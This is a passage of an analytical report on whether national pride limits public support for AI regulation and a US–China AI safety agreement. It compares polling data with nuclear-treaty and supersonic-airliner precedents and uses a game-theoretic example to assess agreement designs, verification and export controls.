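| France | 35% | 47% | 42% | 65% |
| United States | 50% | 44% | 31% | 53% |

The first two columns are from Pew and the third is from the Ipsos survey of 30 countries. The last is from a separate survey of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries, which Ipsos (2026) carried out for Google. It asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to use regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Few people oppose medical progress, and the alternative was about protecting industries rather than people's safety. Answers depend heavily on which goals are compared. In Google's survey, 63% of Germans preferred innovation, but in Lundgren and Tallberg's they strongly preferred safety. India had the lowest share preferring innovation of the 21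 countries, although its preference for safety was the second weakest of the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

South Korea's last two presidents, from rival parties, both promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by Korean companies, to compete in building a national AI model. Yet the country also has one of the world's most comprehensive AI laws. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content, manage the risks of AI used in areas such as health care and hiring, and take extra safety measures with the most powerful models.

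The Act is gentler than that description suggests. It doesn't require a licence before release, its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It also commits the state to supporting the AI industry. Koreans may accept the law easily because it doesn't threaten the country's AI ambitions. South Korea shows that national ambition and binding rules can coexist, but it doesn't show that Koreans would accept a rule that stopped a Korean company from building its next model.

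On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry introduced something close to licensing when it told companies to get government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It dropped the requirement on 15 March, after start-up founders protested. That same month, the government approved a national AI programme with the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The government's 2025 AI guidelines rejected a separate AI law for the time being and adopted the principle of "innovation over restraint". In February 2026, however, India began requiring AI-generated content to be labelled.

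There is little sign that the Indian public demanded the retreat. Companies objected to the permission rule before most people could have heard of it. Even a year later, only 46% of Indians told Pew they had heard or read at least a little about AI, although 71% had "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate it. Many of them must have been expressing general confidence in India or its government. People with that much confidence might accept a licensing scheme if the government proposed one again.

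The French government has appealed to pride in a particular company, the Paris start-up Mistral. President Emmanuel Macron has promoted it as a national and European champion, and in February 2025 he urged television viewers to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. France also tried to protect companies like Mistral from the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. The EU adopted binding rules anyway, and Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

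His complaint appealed to fear of falling behind more than to pride, although pride in Mistral may have made the fear more persuasive. Two years later, France and Germany asked the EU to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI by a year, and the EU has since postponed them by more than that. French voters appear less worried about Brussels than their government is. Among them, 47% trusted the EU to regulate AI, the same share that trusted France to do so.

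## Have people accepted limits on other technologies they were proud of?

People have accepted limits on technologies they were proud of, usually when they could keep the technology and other countries gave something in return. Most Iranians backed the 2015 deal that limited their nuclear programme, and most Americans backed the 1963 treaty that restricted nuclear tests. India's government refused a complete ban on nuclear tests that it considered unfair, and its 1998 tests were popular. The American supersonic airliner is an exception to this pattern, because Congress gave it up in 1971 while foreign rivals kept building theirs.

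### Iran's nuclear programme

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept more inspections, while the United States and five other powers agreed to lift sanctions. Iran could still enrich uranium, a process that makes fuel for power stations and, taken further, material for bombs. The six powers accepted no limits on their own nuclear programmes.

A month later, *Iranian Public Opinion on the Nuclear Agreement* (Mohseni, Gallagher and Ramsay, 2015) reported that, in a telephone survey of 1,000 Iranians, 76% approved of the deal and 85% said it was very important for Iran to develop its nuclear programme. At least 61% therefore held both views, which is four in five of those who approved. People may value the programme for electricity or security rather than out of pride. But 77% thought the deal had made other countries respect Iran more, so most evidently didn't see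 it as a humiliation.

Some respondents approved of the deal because they misunderstood it. Iran had agreed to restrict its nuclear research, but 56% believed it hadn't. About nine in ten of them approved, compared with half of the 33% who knew about the restriction. If everyone had reacted like the better-informed group, approval would have been about 50%. The misunderstanding probably had a smaller effect than this estimate implies, because supporters of President Hassan Rouhani, whose government negotiated the deal, were more likely to misunderstand it and more inclined to like it.

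Approval was also higher among people who expected living standards to improve sooner. Of those who expected a tangible improvement within six months, 87% approved, compared with 53% of those who expected it to take more than two years.

Iranian support for the nuclear deal soon fell. Al-Monitor (2017) reports approval of 62.6% in mid-2016, 55.4% after Donald Trump's election and 67.1% in mid-2017. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. In October 2019, *Iranian Public Opinion under 'Maximum Pressure'* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2019) found that fewer than half of Iranians approved of the deal, for the first time. CISSM, the University of Maryland centre that ran these surveys, reports that 59% wanted Iran to withdraw too. Approval was still 48% in 2021, according to The Iran Primer's *Poll*, which attributes the decline to economic benefits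 that never arrived. The American withdrawal can't be the only cause, since support had already dropped by 13 points in the deal's first year.

Support seems to have declined because Iranians lost faith in the exchange. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that in 2021, 69% supported returning to the limits if the United States began meeting its obligations, but 60% thought it was unlikely to do so. Growing attachment to the programme cannot explain the decline, because the share who called the programme very important was lower in 2024 (74%) and 2025 (73%) than in 2015.

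Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. That autumn Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025), in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, asked 1,000 Iranians which American demands they could accept in return for an end to sanctions.

| Demand | Acceptable | Depends on the rest of the deal | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits like those of 2015 that expire after some years | 21% | 56% | 21% |
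| The same limits, made permanent | 7% | 33% | 57% |
| A permanent end to uranium enrichment | 4% | 20% | 75% |
| Missiles with a quarter of their present range | 2% | 12% | 83% |

Adding an expiry date raised the share of people open to the limits from 40% to 77%. Because the same people judged both versions, this is better evidence of the effect of a single condition than any comparison between countries. But they heard the temporary version first, which may have made the permanent one sound worse.

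Even after the bombing, many Iranians were willing to forgo nuclear weapons if other countries in the region did the same. For the first time, a narrow majority (51%) wanted Iran to develop nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power. Yet 70% of all respondents, and 56% of those who wanted the weapons, supported a regional group whose members would all reject nuclear weapons, share enrichment facilities and check one another's compliance. Some respondents may have been guarded in their answers, since 22% said Iranians were generally afraid to voice political opinions.

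### The 1963 test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The same rules applied to both superpowers, which kept their weapons and could continue testing underground.

Pollsters asked Americans about nuclear testing and the Soviet Union, not about pride in the bomb. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reports that 82% approved of the decision to resume American tests after the Soviets resumed theirs in 1961. The most common reason, which 45% of the public gave, was to stay ahead of Russia. In the same survey, 73% favoured a test-ban agreement, although 26% attached conditions such as inspections.

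These answers are compatible because many people objected only to stopping alone. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reconstructed this from a 1955 survey in which 15% wanted the United States to stop testing hydrogen bombs and 80% wanted it to continue. The interviewers then asked the 80% about an agreement in which all countries, including Russia, would stop. Of these people, 62% thought it was a good idea. Assuming that everyone who wanted to stop anyway would also have supported an agreement, total support was:

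15 + (0.62 × 80) ≈ 65%

Half of the public opposed a one-sided halt but supported a shared one.

An informal halt was less popular. The two countries stopped testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. In July 1961, a month before the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, Americans favoured new American tests by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy's advisers feared that the Soviets were testing secretly underground. Many Americans may have shared this fear or lost patience with negotiations that had produced nothing.

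Opinion remained favourable after the signing. In August 1963, 63% of people who had heard of the treaty wanted the Senate to approve it and 17% didn't. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and in December 64% of those who had heard of it called it a good idea, including some with reservations. In November, 73% of Americans thought that signing the treaty had not made the Soviet Union more peaceful, so support didn't depend on warmer feelings towards the country.

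Fear of radioactive fallout contributed less to public support for limits on nuclear testing than one might expect. Across ten survey results from 1958 to 1963, Graham found that only about 10–20% of the public were worried enough to give fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban.

The treaty also required fairly little of Americans. To win over the military, the government promised more underground tests and stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. Graham argues that the public would have supported a complete ban, and that Kennedy learned this too late. But a private count of senators in 1963 put a complete ban ten votes short of ratification, so public support might not have been enough.

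### India after the 1998 tests

India exploded three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May (Parliament of Australia, *India's tests*, 1999). Indians were proud mainly of their country's new standing. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told parliament that being a nuclear weapons state was "India's due", and support was above 90% in polls taken immediately after the tests.

Those polls are weak evidence of opinion across the whole country. One newspaper telephoned about 1,000 people in eight big cities the day after the first tests, and its deputy editor admitted in an interview with the Hiroshima Peace Media Center that the survey had left out the poor, who were most of the population. According to the Stimson Center's *Assessing Indian Nuclear Attitudes*, the general public paid attention to nuclear issues only around events such as the tests. A column in the Khaleej Times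 cites later polls in which 63–72% of Indians opposed making or using nuclear weapons, though the columnist was arguing against the bomb.

In 1996, India rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The celebrations of its 1998 nuclear tests therefore can't have caused the refusal, although they may have made it harder to reverse. The Irish Times' *Tests seen as sign of might, maturity, on world stage* explains that India thought the treaty discriminated in favour of the five established nuclear powers. Those powers would have accepted the same ban, but only after developing their weapons through decades of testing.

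India was the first country to propose a nuclear test ban, in 1954, but later opposed one. *India and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes the change to concern for national security and survival, a different motive from pride. After the tests, Vajpayee announced a voluntary halt to testing, which India has observed ever since. He also repeated an old offer to renounce nuclear weapons if the other nuclear powers did. This suggests that India objected more to unequal terms than to restraint, but it risked little by making the offer because the other powers were sure to refuse. Without a poll on the treaty, nobody can tell how many ordinary Indians shared the government's objection.

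### An airliner that never flew

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic passenger plane. Britain and France were already building Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tu-144. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, people had long judged a country's standing in aviation by the speed of its aircraft. Supporters of the American plane also promised as many as 50,000 jobs. Opponents warned that it would be unbearably noisy and might damage the ozone layer, causing more skin cancer.

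In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 204 to remove $134 million for two prototypes of the supersonic transport (League of Conservation Voters' *SST I*). Six days later the Senate refused, 51 to 46, to restore the money, even though President Nixon had telephoned a wavering senator to plead for his support (Time's *THE CONGRESS*). In May the Senate voted 58 to 37 against reviving the project (The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971)). By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion on it.

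*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, attributes the project's defeat to growing public opposition, noting that it had already survived technical setbacks and critical government reviews. But the evidence is votes in Congress, which don't show how many Americans were proud of the plane or how many of those would have given it up. Some members may have opposed it simply because of the cost. Those who defended the plane on grounds of prestige also nearly won, since seven representatives changing sides would have reversed the House vote.

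Congress didn't ban supersonic airliners either. It withdrew a subsidy, and a manufacturer could in principle have carried on with its own money.

### Which conditions seem to matter?

| Case | What people could be proud of | Limit | Did rivals accept the same limit? | Did the country keep the achievement? | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2015 | Mastery of nuclear technology | Temporary limits and inspections | No, but they promised to lift sanctions | Yes | 76% approval, below half by 2019 |
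| United States, 1963 | Nuclear strength | No tests except underground | Yes | Yes | About two thirds in favour |
| India, 1996–98 | Becoming a nuclear power | No nuclear tests at all | Yes, but after testing for decades | It could have kept its technology but not tested it | Tests popular in the cities; no poll on the treaty |
| United States, 1971 | Leading in aviation | No more public money for the airliner | No | No | Growing opposition to the plane |

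Reciprocity has the strongest support, because in the 1955 survey it turned a small minority into a majority. It can involve benefits instead of identical limits. Iranians accepted restrictions that the other powers didn't share in exchange for sanctions relief, and lost enthusiasm when the relief disappointed them. In 2025, 83% said that any new deal must include sanctions relief that clearly improved people's lives, and 72% insisted on a step-by-step exchange of concessions and benefits.

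People also seem more willing to accept limits that let them keep the achievement. Iranians were far more open to limiting enrichment than to ending it, and the 1963 treaty left the American arsenal intact. The evidence that recognition of status matters is weaker. Iranians thought the 2015 deal had earned them respect, and India resented a treaty that seemed to favour the established powers, but neither case shows that recognition changes people's minds. Iranians who already liked the deal may have been more inclined to believe that it had earned them respect abroad.

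The airliner met almost none of these conditions. America's rivals carried on, and the country lost prestige and spent money without getting a plane. So none of the conditions can be strictly necessary. People may have accepted the limit because ordinary people would have paid for the plane and lived with its noise, while relatively few would have flown in it. Pride in a planned machine may also be weaker than pride in one that works. Both explanations are easy to produce in hindsight, and other cases might suggest different ones.

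Four cases are too few to show which of the conditions mattered, or how much trusted leaders who recommended a deal influenced people. Governments also ran or paid for all four programmes, whereas private companies lead AI development. People may feel less pride in a company's product than in a state project, or may resent a limit more because they use the product every day. Iran's limits on enrichment did not take away anything people used at home. An AI agreement that left existing chatbots available would be similar, but one that withdrew them would have no parallel in these cases.

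## How far does public pride stand in the way of a US–China agreement on AI safety?

Public pride is probably not the main obstacle to a US–China agreement on AI safety. The American government has resisted restrictions that most voters support, and the Chinese government has a lot of power over how its citizens see a deal. Pride could still make some agreements harder to accept, especially those that look like foreign supervision or an attempt to hold one country back.

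### Bargaining abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a "two-level game". A leader bargains with foreign governments at one level and, at the other, needs the approval of people at home who could block the deal, such as legislators, ministries, companies and voters. Putnam called the range of deals these people would accept the leader's "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets have at least one deal in common.

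Suppose a leader needs half of the public to support a six-month pause. In this invented example, 30% of people are cautious, 40% are competitive, and 30% see no danger and oppose any pause. The cautious and competitive groups both value a pause by their own country alone at 2 points, because it makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely. They value a pause by both countries at 4 points. If the rival continues and gets ahead, cautious people lose 1 point and competitive people lose 10.

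Competitive people therefore gain 4 points from a shared pause if the rival complies, and lose 8 (2 − 10) if it secretly carries on. If they think the chance of cheating is p, the pause is worth this much to them:

4 × (1 − p) − 8 × p = 4 − 12p

They support it as long as they think the chance of cheating is below one in three. Cautious people support all three proposals in the table.

| Proposal | Chance that the rival carries on | Value to competitive people | Total support |
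|---|---|---|---|
| One country pauses alone | 100% | −8 | 30% |
| Both promise to pause, without checks | 50% | −2 | 30% |
| Both pause, with checks | 10% | +2.8 | 70% |

The leader could win domestic approval only for the last proposal. Real public opinion has shifted in a similar way. In 1955, only a small minority of Americans supported ending hydrogen bomb tests, but a majority did when promised that Russia would also stop.

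If pride makes competitive people in the example lose a further 2 points when their country's best laboratories have to stop, the shared pause is worth 2 − 12p to them, and they will tolerate at most a one-in-six chance of cheating. They still support the pause with checks, but by a smaller margin. Pride might therefore matter more by making people demand greater certainty that the rival will comply than by turning them against a pause outright.

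China also has to accept the deal. If its leaders or public refuse to admit American inspectors, there may be no agreement that both countries would accept, even though both want a shared pause. A different way of verifying compliance could then matter more than any change in opinion.

Putnam also pointed out that a small win-set can help a negotiator. A leader who can credibly say that her parliament would reject a concession may get a better offer. This gives leaders a reason to exaggerate how nationalistic their people are, so other governments can't simply trust what leaders say about public opinion.

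### Does American opinion bind the president?

American voters don't seem to be stopping the government from slowing AI down, but they haven't forced it to either. In a Quinnipiac poll, most Americans said they wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, but Donald Trump rejected such calls in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said at his summit with Xi Jinping that month that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

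Trump links pride with opposition to international rules. In a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said he was proud that the United States led the world in AI (Anadolu, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, 2026) and promised to block any "globalist regulation" of the technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*, 2026).

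Three news reports of Trump's speech differ on one important word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", which would include American laws. The other two have "globalist" instead of "robust", which suggests that he objects mainly to rules from international bodies. With either wording, one speech can't show whether pride causes his opposition or is only the way he presents it.

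A president also answers to narrower groups than the whole public. In Politico's poll, Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead over China. A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can always block one. A president can avoid the Senate by making a less formal agreement, but a successor can easily drop it. Barack Obama never submitted the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it three years after it was reached.

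Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, so a president is fairly free to sign or refuse a deal. Trump might find signing one easier than a Democrat would, since voters who worry about China may trust him not to concede too much. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, had that advantage when he visited Beijing in 1972. It is unclear whether the same advantage would apply to a pause in AI.

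Some of the companies that might have blocked a deal have become more open to one. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Sam Altman wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Under Putnam's theory, this should widen the American win-set. But it would do so only if the president cared what the companies thought, and in September he dismissed their warnings.

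### Does Beijing follow nationalist opinion or steer it?

Chinese officials often tell foreign governments that some action has hurt the feelings of the Chinese people. Public feeling may really limit what the officials can agree to, or they may be citing it as a bargaining tactic.

In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss examined when the Chinese government lets people protest against foreign countries. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three Chinese journalists, the authorities allowed large demonstrations outside American diplomatic buildings. They prevented protests in April 2001, after a Chinese pilot died when his fighter collided with an American surveillance plane.

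Weiss argues that the government allowed protests when it wanted to show that backing down would hurt it politically at home, and prevented them when it wanted to show that it was seeking to settle the dispute. These signals work only because the government cannot fully control nationalist anger. If officials could send a crowd home without political risk, foreign diplomats would have no reason to pay attention to it.

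In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested how the Chinese government's statements affect its freedom to act. In two survey experiments, Chinese participants read about territorial and maritime disputes and rated their government's performance.

People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But vague tough talk raised approval even when the government took no action afterward. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising success later, and when it reminded people of past injustices by foreign powers.

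If people reacted to AI as they do to territorial disputes, Chinese leaders could present a pause as patience, and they could do so without breaking a public promise because their criticism of American slowdown proposals has been angry but vague. These are extrapolations. A country that puts off a territorial claim can return to it later, whereas people may fear that a lost lead in AI is gone for good. Reminding people of foreign injustice could also make them more suspicious of an agreement, even if it improved their opinion of their government.

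The events of September 2026 suggest that Chinese officials steer nationalist feeling about AI. State media attacked Dario Amodei's slowdown essay as an attempt to contain China, yet foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also said in his reply that everyone should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Less than two weeks later, Xi agreed to new talks with Trump about AI's risks. The hostile coverage evidently hadn't prevented Xi from agreeing, but it had attacked containment rather than cooperation, so he had little to take back.

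State media had also prepared people to see the talks as a Chinese success. According to Asia Times (2026), state media attributed the American request for talks to fear that China was gaining an advantage, particularly after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Readers who believed this could welcome the negotiations out of pride in Chinese AI. No published survey shows whether they did.

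### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about accidents and to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. They did not agree to any limit on building or releasing AI.

| Meeting | What the governments announced on AI | Effect on AI development |
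|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks between the two governments | None |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents | None |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | None directly, since it limits how armed forces use AI |

The September summit "produced no major breakthroughs", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but analysts thought the new working-level contacts could make relations more stable. The two governments also planned a memorandum on military crisis communications.

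The US and China gave their new dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The White House had said that both sides would use Trump's term. The difference is trivial, but it shows how two governments can describe one agreement in ways that suit their domestic audiences.

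On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Common tests would be useful for a future licensing scheme because each country could judge whether the other's approvals were reliable, though sharing methods doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions and insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese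 one includes a specific rule beyond the military pledge. That pledge extends Xi and Joe Biden's November 2024 agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

The two governments' own interests can explain why the results were so modest, even without public pride. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take aggressive action together.

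Public language may still make the leaders' task harder. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that talk of a race makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without seeming to concede an advantage. Xiao therefore prefers small practical steps to a grand bargain. These include exchanges on safety testing, exercises that simulate AI accidents, work on shared terminology, and ways of communicating about incidents. By November the two governments had announced plans for exchanges on safety testing and for ways of communicating about incidents. Xiao does not measure the effect of race talk, however, and the American experiment on a nationalist text found no clear effect on support for cooperation.

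### Are China's signals promising?

China has repeatedly asked for international AI governance, and its leaders have begun to speak openly about losing control of the technology. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of these statements. MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass humans.

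In October 2023 China's foreign ministry supported discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible", and China proposed a new organisation for cooperation on AI. A year later Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

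The optimists can also point to the government's advisers. MIRI notes that the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025, include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has called for attention to "existential risks" from AI, and Yi Zeng, who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a faster start on a system to manage AI's security risks. His ministry's job is to protect the state, so his interest is harder to dismiss as a gesture to foreigners.

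By China's account, Xi took the same position in private diplomacy. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai think the long-term prospects for cooperation are promising.

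One reason for doubt is that none of these statements, which MIRI selected to show that China wants to cooperate, commits China to delaying a model or admitting an inspector. "Governance" can mean anything from labels on AI-generated videos to a worldwide halt. Xi has expressed concern about loss of control, but China is also pushing to put AI into every part of its economy, and in Shenzhen he described AI as an engine of growth.

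China's proposals would also increase its influence. A framework built around the United Nations would give a large role to developing countries, many of which have signed AI partnerships with Beijing. The proposals may still be sincere, since governments often propose rules that suit them. But proposals that increase China's influence fit easily with Chinese national pride, so they don't show whether China would accept a rule that hurt it.

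The two governments also disagree about who should make any rules. China wants a global body, which is roughly what Trump has promised to block. So far they have got around this by dealing with each other directly.

American signals are no more convincing to Beijing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw these restrictions and changing politics in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an agreement with Trump would last under the next president.

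An action that required a sacrifice would be more convincing evidence. China could hold back a leading model after it failed a safety test, or let foreigners verify how many chips a data centre contains. The United States could block the release of an American model because of a standard that both countries had agreed to. Neither government had announced such a step by early December.

### Which designs would offend national pride least?

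How an agreement's terms affect national standing may matter as much as the public's general level of pride. The table compares three possible agreements and export controls, which the United States imposes alone.

| Design | How it would work | Why it might suit national pride | Why people might resent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | Both countries stop at the same level of AI power | Neither accepts worse terms | A country that is behind may have to stay there |
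| Joint leadership | The two governments write the main rules together | Both gain recognition as leading powers | Each has to treat its rival as an equal |
| National enforcement with shared verification | Each country regulates its own companies and proves to the other that it has done so | No foreign official gives orders | The proof may require intrusive checks |
| Export controls | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China | Americans keep an advantage | People in China may see containment |

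The last two columns are mostly conjecture. No published survey appears to have compared these designs in both countries, so the evidence comes from related cases.

The history of nuclear testing is the best evidence for equal limits, but it also shows that identical rules can still seem unfair. India rejected a test ban with the same rules for every country because the established nuclear powers had already finished their own tests. A Chinese nationalist could make the same complaint about an AI pause that preserved an American lead. Many Americans could make it too, because they believe China is ahead and would expect a pause to preserve its lead.

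A limit on AI capabilities could avoid some of the resentment in the country that is behind. If the US and China both promised not to build AI that improves itself without human approval, the country behind could keep catching up until it reached that limit. The country ahead would then give up more, so its citizens might be the ones who felt cheated.

Both governments could present an agreement that they lead jointly as a success, and Chinese officials already describe the two countries in similar terms. In May, Guo Jiakun called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). It is unclear from the Iranian nuclear deal whether such recognition persuades the public.

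Americans would get less from this kind of recognition if they already think of their country as the leader, and some might see shared leadership as a demotion. Other countries might also object. An agreement written by the US and China would be hard to reconcile with China's promise to give developing countries a voice.

People who dislike foreign rules might find national enforcement with shared verification the easiest design to accept. Each country would pass its own law and use its own inspectors, then share agreed evidence, such as records of how many chips a data centre has and how much electricity it uses. This would suit the mild Chinese preference for national rules that Lundgren and Tallberg found, though people might think differently about a law that foreigners could check.

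Verification can reduce people's fear of cheating but also hurt their pride. In the earlier example, a shared pause was worth 4 − 12p points to competitive people before accounting for pride, where p is the chance of cheating. If light checks leave a 30% chance of cheating and offend nobody, the pause is worth 0.4 points. Strict checks that cut the chance to 10% raise this to 2.8, but people may resent foreigners inspecting their country's laboratories. They still prefer strict checks to light ones if this resentment lowers the value by less than 2.4 points, and they reject a pause with strict checks if it lowers the value by more than 2.8.

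Negotiators could try to make data centre inspections seem less humiliating, instead of weakening them, by making them mutual or having a neutral body carry them out. Few people might care about the inspections anyway, because they are technical and most of the public would never hear about them.

Supporters of export controls argue that if China can't get the best chips, American companies can take more time over safety without losing their lead. Amodei's September essay relies on this reasoning, although he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

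The drawback is that China, whose cooperation he needs, can see the slowdown and the controls as one plan to hold it back, and Chinese officials did respond that way. Their response is good evidence about official rhetoric but weaker evidence about public opinion, because the public heard about the essay largely through state media.

The November summit suggests that controls don't rule out every agreement. Xi met Trump days after the new restrictions and still accepted the pledge on military decisions. But the pledge didn't require either country to slow its companies down, so it doesn't show that China would accept a pause while the controls remained.

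The United States could instead offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese limits, much as it offered Iran relief from sanctions. Chinese leaders could then present the deal as the end of an injustice, while American leaders could point to new limits on Chinese AI. But the offer may now win fewer concessions. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind, but Chinese leaders may now value self-sufficiency more than access to American chips, whether out of pride or for security.
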